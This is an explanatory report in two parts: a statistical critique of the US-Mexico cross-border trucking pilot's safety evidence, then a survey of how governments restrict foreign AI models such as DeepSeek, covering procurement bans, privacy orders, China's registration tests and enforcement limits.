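Inspectors tend to pick out trucks that look faulty, which could explain some of the gap if it affected American trucks more than the participants' trucks. FMCSA tested this idea in 2014 and reported the result in its *United States-Mexico Cross-Border Long-Haul Trucking Pilot Program Report to Congress* (2015). Inspectors in 26 states examined more than 2,000 trucks chosen at random. They put 22.3% of the vehicles and 5.3% of the drivers out of service, slightly more than the 20.3% and 5.0% in ordinary inspections that year. Picking out faulty-looking trucks therefore does not explain the participants' advantage, though it may have distorted the 1996 figures.

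The type of inspection, if anything, put Mexican carriers at a disadvantage, because they received the most thorough kind more often than American carriers did. That kind includes the underside of the truck, where inspectors find many brake faults. When FMCSA counted only these full inspections, the participants' vehicle rate was 9.2%, compared with 24.2% for American and Canadian trucks nationwide and 20.9% in the four border states.

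The number of inspections is a bigger problem. Even excluding the first stage, the participants had 45.1 inspections per truck over the three years, compared with 2.3 for American trucks. If a truck develops one serious fault every six months and is inspected every week, inspectors will soon find each fault and have it repaired, so the truck will fail about one inspection in 26. A truck that is rarely inspected can run with the same fault for weeks and will fail any inspection during that time. Frequent inspections also encourage owners to fix faults early. The participants' low failure rate may therefore be partly a result of the inspections. That would be evidence that inspections work, but it would make the rate a weaker guide to how carriers behave when inspections are rare.

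The owner-operators raised a different problem with the driver rates. The OOIDA Foundation's *Review of the United States-Mexico Cross-Border Long-Haul Trucking Pilot Program* (2015) compared drivers cited for not speaking English. Inspectors ordered about 71% of those working for American carriers off the road, but only 0.07% of those working for Mexican carriers, out of almost 83,000 citations. If inspectors treat the same violation as serious for one group and minor for the other, the two groups' out-of-service rates do not measure the same thing.

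This is a strong criticism of the driver rates for Mexican carriers in general. It applies much less to the participants, because FMCSA tested drivers' English before they started and turned many away. It has no bearing on the vehicle rates, because a driver's English does not affect whether the brakes are worn.

### Who got in

The participants had better records than other Mexican carriers before the 2007 project began. Over the previous four years, inspectors had put 12.2% of their vehicles out of service, compared with 18.2% for other carriers that had applied for long-haul authority. The rates for drivers were 0.3% and 1.0%.

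FMCSA's first review removed 138 applicants, but it does not seem to have weeded out bad carriers. The auditors found that the rejected carriers had slightly better safety records than the rest, with 15.5% of vehicles out of service against 19.1%. FMCSA had excluded some of them for reasons unrelated to the condition of their trucks, such as carrying passengers or hazardous goods. Others had security problems or unpaid fines.

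The selection mostly happened later. FMCSA gave safety audits to 100 carriers, of which 32 failed. Only 30 of the 68 that passed then filed proof of insurance. A carrier therefore ended up in the project only if it could pass an audit and thought that long-haul permits were worth the cost, and both are likely to go with a well-run company. (About 340 other applicants had sent incomplete forms, and FMCSA could not reach another 297 or learned that they were no longer interested. Together with the 138 rejected and the 100 audited, this makes 875 carriers, although the agency gave the auditors only 775 applications. Some must appear twice.)

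FMCSA replied that carriers unable to pass its checks would never get a permit anyway, so its sample did not need to represent them. This is a good answer as long as the checks stay the same. When the auditors asked whether FMCSA would keep the criminal background checks after a full opening, officials first said they had not decided. The agency later said it had no plans to change the checks.

Seven of the second program's 15 carriers received credit for time in the 2007 project and skipped the first stage. They had already shown that they could operate under American inspections, so the good results from 2011 to 2014 are a less independent confirmation than they seem.

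### Most of the trucks stayed near the border

In the second program, two carriers accounted for 90% of the border crossings and 80% of the inspections. The busiest, Servicio de Transporte Internacional y Local, mainly delivered Toyota parts to a place within two miles of the border. By June 2014 it had made 13,598 trips into the United States, and only 99 of them had gone beyond the commercial zone. Inspectors had examined its trucks on 18 of those 99 trips.

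The OOIDA Foundation calculated that trucks in the program as a whole averaged 53.8 miles per crossing, which it said could "hardly be considered long-haul". The participants drove 1.5 million miles, 17% of them outside the border states. Within those states, FMCSA did not separate miles driven inside the commercial zones from miles driven beyond them, so the auditors could not say how much of the driving was long-haul.

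The OOIDA Foundation quotes the advisory group's count of 20,918 trips, of which 1,150 went beyond the border zone. Inspectors carried out 728 inspections on those 1,150 trips, all but nine of them at the border. A border inspection shows whether a truck is fit to start a long journey, but not whether the driver is still within the legal hours in Oklahoma the next day.

This matters most for the driver rate. According to Frittelli, the most common violations by American truck drivers are exceeding the legal hours and falsifying the logbook, and drivers on short trips have little reason to do either. A federal study of serious crashes found that where the truck was mainly responsible, the critical factor was the driver in 87% of cases and a fault in the truck in about 10%. So the program produced good data on brakes and tires but much less on tired drivers, who are probably the greater danger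 on a long journey. FMCSA reviewed the electronic monitors' records every week for possible violations of the hours rules, which helped fill the gap, but the monitors covered few long trips.

### What 5,545 inspections were worth

FMCSA aimed for 4,100 inspections and got 5,545. The auditors removed 1,236 checks of drivers who were not part of the program and worked only in the commercial zone, which left 4,309, still above the target. But FMCSA had set that target assuming the inspections would be spread over 46 carriers. Trucks from the same company share mechanics, managers and operating practices, so the hundredth inspection of one carrier adds less information than the first inspection of another.

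**Illustration 1: inspections of the same carrier.** Statisticians describe this similarity with a correlation, which is 0 if two inspections of the same carrier have no more in common than inspections of different carriers, and 1 if they always give the same result. Nobody has published the correlation for these trucks, so assume it was 0.05. With *N* inspections spread evenly at *m* per carrier, the number of independent inspections that would give the same information is

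*N* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × 0.05).

Spread evenly over 15 carriers, 5,545 inspections are about 370 each. They are worth 5,545 ÷ 19.4, or about 285 independent inspections.

The inspections were spread unevenly, from four at each of two carriers to 3,080 at the busiest. In that case, *m* is the sum of the squares of the carriers' inspection counts divided by *N*, which gives large carriers more weight. Here *m* is about 2,103, so the 5,545 inspections provide about as much information as 52 independent ones (5,545 ÷ 106).

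The original plan called for fewer inspections but would have provided much more evidence, because 4,100 inspections spread over 46 carriers would have been worth about 760 independent ones. Under the same assumption, inspections of a single carrier can never be worth more than 20 independent ones, so FMCSA could not make up for missing carriers by inspecting the participating carriers more often.

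With 52 independent inspections, a measured rate of 8.9% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so the true rate for carriers of this kind could be as high as 17%, which is still below the American 22%. At an assumed correlation of 0.2, however, the inspections are equivalent to only about 13 independent ones, and the margin of error is wide enough to include the American rate. The calculation also overstates the precision of the result, because FMCSA based its vehicle rate on only 1,080 inspections. The rest either checked only the driver or took place in the first stage, which the agency left out because ordinary carriers do not face inspection at every crossing.

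FMCSA itself checked whether the two big carriers had distorted the results. It averaged the carriers' individual rates, so that each company counted equally. The vehicle rate fell from 8.9% to 8.0% and the driver rate from 0.2% to 0.1%, so the good results did not come only from the two busiest companies. The check doesn't solve the problem of having so few companies.

The auditors did not publish the results of the busiest carrier's 18 inspections on long-haul trips. Even if none of them had found a serious fault, the true fault rate could still be as high as about 15%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of 18 inspections in a row without a serious fault is (1 − *p*)¹⁸, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 15%.

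A perfect record over 18 inspections would still have been useful evidence about vehicles, because trucks with the American fault rate of 22% would have only about a 1% chance of passing them all. It would have shown almost nothing about drivers, because drivers with the American rate of 5.3% would pass all 18 inspections 38% of the time.

### Too few carriers by any count

The auditors had also calculated that the 2007 project needed 118 carriers to estimate a vehicle out-of-service rate of up to 10% for all 775 applicants, to within five percentage points and with 95% confidence. The standard formula gives the same result. For a very large population, it gives 1.96² × 0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 0.05², or about 138 carriers, and adjusting for a population of 775 reduces this to 118.

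FMCSA thought that 775 was much too large, since most of the applicants would never qualify for a permit, but it did not offer its own number. If the population is only the 68 carriers that passed the safety audit, the same formula requires a sample of 46, which is still well above 29. A sample of 29 is enough only if the population is the 30 carriers that also filed insurance papers. But then the sample is almost the whole population, and the project provides no evidence about carriers that might apply later if permits became permanent.

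In 2014 the auditors accepted a lower standard, 90% confidence with a margin of error of ten percentage points. They still found that 15 carriers would be a large enough sample only if no more than 18 were ever likely to seek long-haul work. Twice that many had applied to the program.

### How the conditions thinned the evidence

The supervision meant to make the programs safe was part of the reason for the small numbers. The clearest case is Trinity Industries de Mexico, a carrier with ten trucks. During its 79 days in the 2007 project, its trucks averaged 16 border inspections a day, compared with less than one a day for the rest of that year.

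Trinity gained nothing in return, because it never sent a truck beyond the commercial zone. It told FMCSA that the checks were costly, left in February 2008 and went back to its old commercial-zone permit. It later applied to the second program but withdrew before joining. The OOIDA Foundation's list of applicants gives the reason as "internal issues".

The owner-operators' association, however, described Trinity as a dangerous carrier with more than 112 violations per truck in the year before the project. The auditors confirmed the figure but found it misleading. Trinity had 1,124 violations, but most concerned the trailers it used, which numbered at least 106. Only 74 violations were serious enough to put a vehicle or driver out of service. Trinity was also inspected 611 times that year, while American carriers with about ten trucks averaged eight inspections. Its out-of-service rates,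 11.17% for vehicles and 0.16% for drivers, were well below the American averages.

If Trinity had stayed and performed as before, the project's vehicle rate would have been 9.17% instead of 8.29%, so its departure did not distort the result by much. But the project lost a carrier, and the same costs may have kept others from joining.

Officials gave other reasons for the low turnout. The transportation secretary blamed uncertainty about whether the 2007 project would continue, and FMCSA staff mentioned the price of insurance. For the second program, they pointed to its temporary status and the sudden end of the first. Mexican carriers also had few American customers who could give them a load for the trip home, and the ban on domestic deliveries kept them from picking up other work on the way.

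Nobody has measured how much each of these reasons mattered, since the auditors did not ask the carriers that stayed away. But several of the reasons came from the restrictions or the political fight over them, so opponents of the programs could complain of a small sample that they had helped to produce. Low participation was therefore weak evidence against Mexican carriers, though the small sample still gave FMCSA no basis for saying how later carriers would behave.

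### FMCSA's reply: 952 other carriers

FMCSA argued that it had never planned to rely only on the participants. Hundreds of Mexican-owned carriers were already driving long distances in the United States under other permits, and the agency had said in its 2011 proposal that it would study them too. Its report to Congress covers 260 *certificate carriers*, which are based in Mexico and had received limited permits before 2002, and 692 *enterprise carriers*, which have Mexican owners but are based in the United States. Both groups had lower out-of-service rates than American carriers.

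The auditors found the agency's arithmetic on these carriers correct. They did not test whether the carriers were similar to the ones that would come later, because Congress had limited their audit to the program's applicants and participants. The audit is therefore not evidence for or against FMCSA's main argument.

The OOIDA Foundation objected that enterprise carriers are American companies for practical purposes, since they have offices in the United States and follow all American rules. Without them, FMCSA has only the 260 certificate carriers. The objection is fair because the original worry was about companies whose yards, records and drivers were in Mexico. Certificate carriers are a better comparison, but FMCSA stopped issuing their permits in 2002, so by 2014 they were established operators rather than newcomers.

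Some of the foundation's other objections are weaker. It said nobody could validly compare 5,545 inspections with 14.4 million American ones, but a large comparison group does no harm. The problem is the small number of Mexican carriers. The foundation also said FMCSA should have compared Mexican carriers with American ones in the border states. The agency had done so, and found that inspectors there put 19.4% of American and Canadian vehicles out of service, compared with 8.9% of participants' vehicles.

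The foundation's comparison of three border states had mixed results. Mexican vehicles did worse than American ones in Arizona and California but better in Texas, and Mexican drivers did worse in California and Texas but better in Arizona. Its 12.2% figure for Mexican drivers in Texas is hard to reconcile with FMCSA's national rates of 1.5% to 1.7% for enterprise and certificate carriers, because almost all of those carriers' inspections took place in border states. The foundation and FMCSA used the same federal database, so they must have counted differently.

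### Crashes

Out-of-service rates are only a proxy for crashes, which are what people care about. The second program had one reportable crash, when a motorist drove in front of a participant's truck on a private driveway in San Diego. At the American and Canadian rate of 0.52 crashes per million miles, about 0.8 crashes would be expected over the program's 1.5 million miles. One crash is close to that, but so little driving would not reveal much even if the participants were dangerous. The 95% interval for their true crash rate runs from almost zero to about seven times the American and Canadian rate.

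The data on the 952 other carriers are more informative here, and less reassuring. Enterprise carriers had 208 crashes in 312 million miles, or 0.67 per million miles, 29% above the rate for American and Canadian carriers. Certificate carriers had 0.74 crashes per million miles, compared with 0.62 for similar American and Canadian companies. FMCSA reported that neither difference was statistically significant.

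The result for enterprise carriers is less reassuring than it sounds. They had 208 crashes, compared with about 161 if they had crashed at the American and Canadian rate. If crashes were independent of each other, chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. FMCSA used a method that also allows for uncertainty in the mileage, which makes it harder for a difference to count as significant. The mileage is itself doubtful, because the agency multiplied each company's stated miles for one year by three, even though about half of the enterprise carriers had received their permits during the program. Companies that operated for only part of the program would have driven fewer miles than this assumes, so their true crash rate would be higher.

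The gap is much smaller for crashes that killed or injured someone, at 0.24 per million miles against 0.20. Both gaps are far smaller than the 2.8-fold difference that truckers' groups later cited for 2016. In 2015, one could reasonably have concluded that Mexican-owned carriers had somewhat more crashes than American ones, or that the data were too rough to tell. FMCSA relied mainly on inspections when it said the carriers were at least as safe as American ones.

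### Safe participants and unknown successors

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *United States to Expand Trade Opportunities with Mexico through Safe Cross-Border Trucking* (2015) announced that all Mexican carriers could apply for long-haul permits and said the pilot had "tested and validated" their safety. Representative Peter DeFazio, the senior Democrat on the House Transportation Committee, had read the same audit differently, saying "We still don't know the answer" in Transport Topics' *Fate of Cross-Border Trucking Still Unclear*.

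The 15 participants kept their trucks in better condition than American carriers did, and the auditors confirmed this from their own analysis of the records. The finding holds up against most objections to the comparison because it describes only what these carriers did and requires no assumptions about anyone else.

The program's results can predict the safety of future carriers only if those carriers resemble the ones already observed. FMCSA gave two reasons to think they would. Twelve of the 15 participants had five trucks or fewer, about the same proportion as among trucking companies in Mexico. The agency also expected few newcomers, because so few Mexican companies could make money on long-haul trips. The auditors replied that 15 companies were too few for the size comparison to mean much. The expectation of few newcomers was reasonable for the first year or two, but by 2020 about 66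 Mexican carriers were running cross-border services with some 600 trucks, compared with 13 carriers and 55 trucks in the program at its end.

The better reason to expect newcomers to be safe is that they had to meet nearly the same conditions, from the safety audit to the 90-day decals. The pilot was decent evidence that this system could admit a small number of well-run carriers and keep them that way. Inspectors would have a chance to catch any bad carrier that got through. FMCSA said it would keep inspecting the trucks and tracking each carrier's record, and those inspections could supply the evidence that the pilot lacked.

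## Which governments restrict foreign AI, and on what stated grounds

The United States kept nearly all Mexican carriers out of long-haul trucking, whoever their customers were. Most restrictions on foreign AI are narrower and limit only what public employees may run on government computers. The main exceptions are China's requirement that public AI services register before they open and an American rule on software in cars. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, found no general commercial ban on Chinese models in the United States in mid-October, and federal actions later that autumn did not create one.

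### Government computers and purchases

Congress first restricted foreign AI in the military. Section 1532 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, bars the Pentagon from using or buying AI from DeepSeek, its parent High-Flyer, or China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The ban also covers contractors, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), though the defense secretary can grant case-by-case waivers for purposes such as scientific research.

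Civilian agencies came under a similar rule on July 24, 2026, when the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered them to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove the ones they had. DHS did not publish the order until October. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), the order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models, and agencies had 60 days to ask for an exception, for instance because removal would interfere with critical work. If the 60 days ran from July 24, they ended four weeks before DHS published the order.

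DHS was concerned that DeepSeek's servers are in China, where intelligence agencies have wide legal powers to enter private companies' systems, and that the service collects personal data and may track users. It added that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". The order also covers products from American vendors that run DeepSeek's weights on their own machines, where the concerns about servers and data collection do not apply. Only the malware concern applies to those products, and DHS raised it only as a possibility. The specific flaws it cited were in DeepSeek's iPhone app. DHS did not name Moonshot or Alibaba, although both are subject to the same Chinese laws.

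DeepSeek can contest the order only through the procedure in the 2018 supply-chain law behind it, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains. An interagency body, the Federal Acquisition Security Council, recommends an exclusion, and the company has 30 days to respond. Officials may then rescind or amend the recommendation. After an order comes out, the company has 60 days to appeal to the federal appeals court in Washington. These steps don't require officials to say what DeepSeek would have to change, so there is no set condition the company could meet to have the order lifted.

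The 2018 law is not specific to China. An earlier order removed products of Acronis, a cybersecurity company based in Switzerland, from intelligence agencies' systems, according to PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*. President Trump also told all agencies to stop using the Claude models of Anthropic, an American developer, after a dispute over the limits it placed on their military use, according to Polsinelli's *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*. Because that dispute was over terms of use, it does not show that American models have to pass the check that DeepSeek failed.

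Three pending proposals would widen the federal bans:

- **The China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670).** Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced it on October 1, 2026. Zhou reports that it would bar the whole federal government from using AI models made by "foreign entities of concern", or software that relies on them, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. The White House budget office would have 60 days to write the rules.
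- **The No Adversarial AI Act.** The Federal Acquisition Security Council would keep a list of models from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea that agencies could not buy or use without an exemption. According to ThePrint, a developer could get off the list by proving that no foreign adversary controls or influences it. The sponsor, Representative John Moolenaar, was still writing "if passed" in the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026) on October 19.
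- **Section 1651 of the Senate's defense bill for fiscal 2027.** The Armed Services Committee sent the bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4784* (2026), to the full Senate on June 15. According to Zhou, the section would bar the Pentagon from using models from a range of Chinese developers. It names large technology companies (Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Xiaomi) as well as the AI specialists DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Zhipu and 01.ai. It was not yet law in mid-October. Congress finished its last two defense bills in December.

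The No Adversarial AI Act comes closest to setting a condition for removal from its list, but it requires proof about who owns and influences the developer. A model that passed every safety test would stay on the list if its developer remained under Chinese control.

Section 1651 also covers "derivative models", which Zhou describes as models substantially derived from a restricted one. Developers can derive a model by fine-tuning (further training on new examples), distillation (training a new model on the old one's answers), quantization (storing the parameters less precisely) or merging several models' parameters. The Pentagon could often recognize a fine-tuned or quantized copy, because its parameters still closely resemble the original's. A distilled model has its own parameters, so officials would need to see the training records to identify it. The section's coverage would also depend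 on how the Pentagon interpreted "substantially", since an American company might use a few thousand answers from a Chinese model among millions of other training examples.

Several states moved faster than the federal government. By mid-February 2025, the governors of Texas, New York and Virginia had restricted DeepSeek on government devices, and legislators in Georgia and Kansas had introduced bills against Chinese models, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). Virginia's order also covered anyone using state wireless networks, which would include visitors on their own phones.

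Other governments made similar decisions after DeepSeek's rise in January 2025. Taiwan's premier, Cho Jung-tai, barred government agencies from using it in early February, citing information security and the risk of data passing to China. On February 4, Australia's Home Affairs Department directed federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and block access to them, after finding an unacceptable security risk. South Korea's foreign, trade and defense ministries blocked it on their computers the same month, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). The Czech government banned it from public administration in July.

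India's finance ministry restricted AI tools regardless of origin. In January 2025 it told staff not to use tools such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek on office devices, because confidential documents could leak through any of them. If the danger is that employees will enter confidential information into another company's system, that company's nationality is only part of it.

### Data-protection orders

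Privacy regulators have gone further than procurement officials by issuing orders that affect ordinary users. On January 28, 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored the data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On January 30, the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data.

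The Garante had done much the same to an American company in 2023, when it stopped OpenAI from processing Italians' data, making ChatGPT unavailable in Italy for about four weeks. The rule applied regardless of a company's nationality, and the Garante lifted the order after OpenAI explained its use of personal data more clearly, gave people a way to object and added an age check.

In Germany, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, objected to DeepSeek's transfer of users' personal data to China. The European Union has not approved China for free transfers of personal data, so companies that send data there must protect it with contracts and technical safeguards. Kamp found that DeepSeek had not done so, and asked it in May 2025 to meet the requirements or withdraw its app from German stores. When DeepSeek did neither, Kamp reported the app to Apple and Google in June as illegal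 content and left them to decide whether to remove it.

The transfer rule applies to every company, and in 2023 regulators fined Meta €1.2 billion under it for sending Europeans' data to the United States. But a Chinese company may be unable to comply. If the objection is that Chinese authorities can demand data from any company in China, DeepSeek cannot remove that power by contract. DeepSeek could still keep the data in Europe and restrict access from China, though this would cost money and regulators would need a way to check it.

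The clearest resolution came in South Korea, where DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in February 2025 on the advice of the Personal Information Protection Commission. The commission found that DeepSeek had sent users' data abroad without their consent, including their prompts, which went to a cloud company linked to ByteDance. DeepSeek stopped sending the prompts, revised its privacy policy and restored the app in late April. The commission had objected to data practices that DeepSeek could change while remaining a Chinese company.

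### China's registration rules

China restricts foreign AI through a registration requirement. Its interim measures on generative AI took effect on August 15, 2023. Under them, a provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering it to the public. By the end of March 2025 the regulator had registered 346 services.

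A technical standard from February 2024 sets out the test. The provider assembles at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, which range from discrimination and privacy violations to content that undermines state power or "core socialist values". Reviewers check at least 1,000 answers, and 90% must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate list of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a list it should answer. The 5% limit prevents a provider from passing with a model that refuses everything.

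Chinese developers take the same test, so the rule formally treats domestic and foreign models alike, but it keeps most foreign models out. Few foreign developers would train a model to follow the Communist Party's line on politics, and the standard also directs companies that build on someone else's model to choose a registered one. Apple, for example, turned to Alibaba for the AI features of iPhones sold in China.

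American companies are responsible for some of the gap. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, and OpenAI began blocking access to its API from there in July 2024. Because both barriers exist, nobody can say how many American models would have been registered if their owners had sought it. The measures exempt systems that a company does not offer to the public, so a Chinese engineering firm may run a foreign open-weight model for its own staff.

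### Trade blacklists and the rule on cars

The US Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign companies to which Americans may not export controlled goods, software or technology without a licence. The list came under discussion again after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), citing Axios, reported that the department had considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories the year before. Officials had also discussed public warnings, an executive order that would make American hosts of Chinese models liable for security failures, and supply-chain rules against Chinese open-source models. The supply-chain rules had failed because other officials feared they would harm innovation, but some of those officials had since left.

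By mid-October the department had listed no Chinese developer for copying American models, according to Zhou. A listing restricts exports to a company, not downloads from it. It makes American chips and software harder for the company to buy and may deter customers, but it does not by itself make using the company's models illegal. ChinaTechNews therefore overstated the effect when it said a listing would effectively block American access to a company's technology. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, yet the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report of November 20 with the Select Committee on the CCP, described the weights of Zhipu's newest model as publicly available.

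Two proposals in Congress would go further. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 would prohibit imports of AI technology developed in China. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed it as introduced a year later. Representative Bill Huizenga's draft would have the government identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly copy American models and consider blacklisting or sanctioning them, according to Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (April 2026). If officials used emergency economic powers for the sanctions, they could restrict both purchases from these entities and sales to them.

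The United States already has one broad commercial restriction that covers some Chinese AI. In January 2025 the Commerce Department prohibited the sale of new passenger cars whose internet connection or automated driving software comes from suppliers linked to China or Russia. The software ban began with model year 2027, and a ban on connection hardware starts with 2030. Carmakers that China or Russia owns or controls cannot sell connected cars with the covered technology, even if they build them in the United States. The department said it was concerned that a hostile government could collect data about drivers and roads or take control of cars remotely.

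This rule is based on origin, and American software does not go through an equivalent review. A company can apply for a specific authorization by showing how it would deal with the risk. The rule excludes heavy trucks, which the department planned to handle separately, and exempts most open-source software that anyone may freely use and modify. A future rule on open-weight models would have to drop the open-source exemption to have much effect.

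### Warnings and disclosure

Government warnings have no legal force, but companies that sell to the government tend to follow them. On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's international name) of copying American models on an industrial scale. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) quotes the agencies as saying the companies used "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation". This ground differs from DHS's. A hospital that uses one of these models may be supporting a company that copied from Anthropic or OpenAI, but the copying does not in itself endanger the hospital's patients.

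In November officials were considering a milder measure, according to a Reuters report carried in ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). It would require American companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese models, and would apply to companies such as Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. The aim was to discourage the use of Chinese models without new restrictions that would anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. The joint House report, published two days after that story, has a set of recommendations under the heading "Know What Is Running".

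A disclosure rule of this kind would treat models differently based on their origin. An origin-neutral version would require each company to name every model behind its service, whoever developed it, and customers who cared about Chinese models would learn just as much.

### The measures compared

| Measure | Stated ground | Origin-based or neutral | Same test for domestic products? | Exit condition |
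|---|---|---|---|---|
| US defense act, section 1532 (in force) | Security of defense systems | Origin-based | No | None; case-by-case waivers |
| DHS order on DeepSeek (in force) | Chinese access to data; possible malware | Names one company, largely for its location | No | No stated finding; appeal or rescission |
| H.R. 10670 (proposed) | Security of federal systems | Origin-based | No | None reported; limited exceptions |
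| Section 1651 (proposed) | Security of defense systems | Origin-based, including derivatives | No | None reported |
| No Adversarial AI Act (proposed) | Foreign adversaries' influence | Origin-based | No | Proof of no adversary control or influence |
| US connected-vehicle rule (in force) | Data collection and remote control | Origin-based | No | Authorization if the risk is dealt with |
| Australian and Taiwanese government bans (February 2025) | Information security | Aimed at DeepSeek | No | No stated finding |
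| Italian order on DeepSeek (January 2025) | Unlawful data processing | Neutral | Yes | Compliance with privacy law |
| Berlin report on DeepSeek's app (June 2025) | Unlawful data transfers to China | Neutral | Yes | Adequate safeguards, or no transfers |
| South Korean app suspension (February to April 2025) | Data sent abroad without consent | Neutral | Yes | Corrections, which DeepSeek made |
| Chinese registration (in force) | Content, security and social stability | Neutral in form | Yes | Passing the assessment |

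The privacy measures come closest to safety conditions that a foreign company can meet. The security measures mostly depend on who controls the developer, which the developer usually cannot change, so better evidence about a model would not end them. Basing a restriction on control does not make it a disguised trade restriction, since control by a hostile government may be the real hazard.

### Enforcement against a service, an app and a file

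A government can shut down a hosted model quickly if it has authority over the provider. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including its American customers.

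When the provider is abroad and ignores the order, as DeepSeek at first did in Italy, a government has to work through domestic companies. It can have internet providers block the service's addresses, as the Chinese measures allow when a foreign service breaks the rules. Users can get around a block with a virtual private network, which makes their traffic appear to come from another country. A government has more control over its own networks. DHS encouraged agencies to watch for unusual traffic and prevent data from leaving until they had removed DeepSeek.

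Apps are easier to stop because most people get them from Apple or Google, so a regulator has to persuade only two companies. But when South Korea suspended DeepSeek's app from the stores, people who already had it could still use it, and the website still worked. The suspension slowed the service's growth while the commission investigated, and that was enough to get DeepSeek to make corrections.

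Blocking a provider does not stop people from running a model whose weights have been published. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive and takes about 67 minutes to download over an office connection of one gigabit per second. The US government could order American websites to stop distributing the file, but copies would remain on foreign sites and on the computers of everyone who had downloaded it. The traffic monitoring that DHS recommended would not detect a copy that someone runs privately.

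The House committees make this point by comparing AI with equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Congress had to fund a $5 billion program to remove that equipment from American networks, but engineers could find it. AI models are harder to trace because people can adapt them, rename them and build them into products that do not disclose where the models came from.

A government can still regulate the people who use the weights. It can start most simply with its own computers, by searching them for the files and disciplining employees. It can also require contractors to certify what they use, or make cloud companies responsible for the models they host, as the shelved proposal for an executive order would have done. Cloud hosts are a practical target because few companies own enough powerful chips to serve a very large model to many customers. A rule for cloud companies would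 not affect people who run smaller models on a single workstation.

A contractor may certify in good faith that it uses no Chinese AI and be wrong. For example, a software company might buy a document-search tool from a supplier that built it on a model a third firm had fine-tuned from Qwen and renamed. To find the mistake, an inspector would need the supplier's copy of the weights and a reason to check them. Some contractors will avoid the risk by dropping every open-weight model whose history they cannot document, including American ones.

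## The case for restricting foreign AI on safety and security grounds

Most supporters of restrictions on foreign AI are worried about China, and their central claim is that the danger comes from whoever controls the developer. The fullest version of this argument is in *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Remler argues that any capable AI system carries some risks but that the most significant ones are "products of the political system that builds, shapes, and deploys these systems". Some of the arguments for this position apply mainly to hosted models, others apply only to published weights, and one is not about safety.

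### Companies that cannot refuse their government

Supporters of restrictions usually begin with China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires organizations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with" the state's intelligence work, within the limits of the law. Tanner (2017) examined the statute soon after China enacted it, in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand this help, and Articles 16 and 17 let them examine files and take over communications equipment and buildings. The law gives no one a right to refuse. Officials may detain people who obstruct intelligence work, but the text leaves open whether declining to help counts as obstruction. The law also has no procedure for suspending an improper demand or challenging it in court, whereas American companies have often sued over such demands.

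Scholars disagree about how far the duty extends. The law does not define "intelligence", but Article 11 describes the agencies' task as gathering information on foreign-linked activities that harm China's security. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* says this could mean only terrorists, spies and dissidents, but considers a broader meaning more likely given later rules on counterespionage. A May 2017 draft listed "enterprises" among those who must help, while the final text mentions only "organizations". Tanner treats the change as a softening, but Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for the Swedish National China Centre, concludes that the drafters chose the general word so that no kind of organization would be exempt.

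The argument depends little on the wording of Article 7. Carlsson writes that the law confirmed what already happened in practice, and that Chinese companies find it hard to refuse the party-state because of its power, not because of any statute. If so, repealing Article 7 would change little. It would also not be very reassuring if a company's lawyers said that the law does not reach its foreign subsidiaries, as Huawei's lawyers did in 2018.

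The security argument is strong for hosted models because the provider has the users' prompts. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP, in a report quoted by CyberScoop, called DeepSeek's website and app "a direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering on Americans' private data". Storing the data outside China helps only partly because, according to Remler, the leading Chinese developers reserve the right to share data within the company and say they will comply with lawful government requests. Users also have no technical way to check that the provider is running the advertised model or leaving its answers unaltered.

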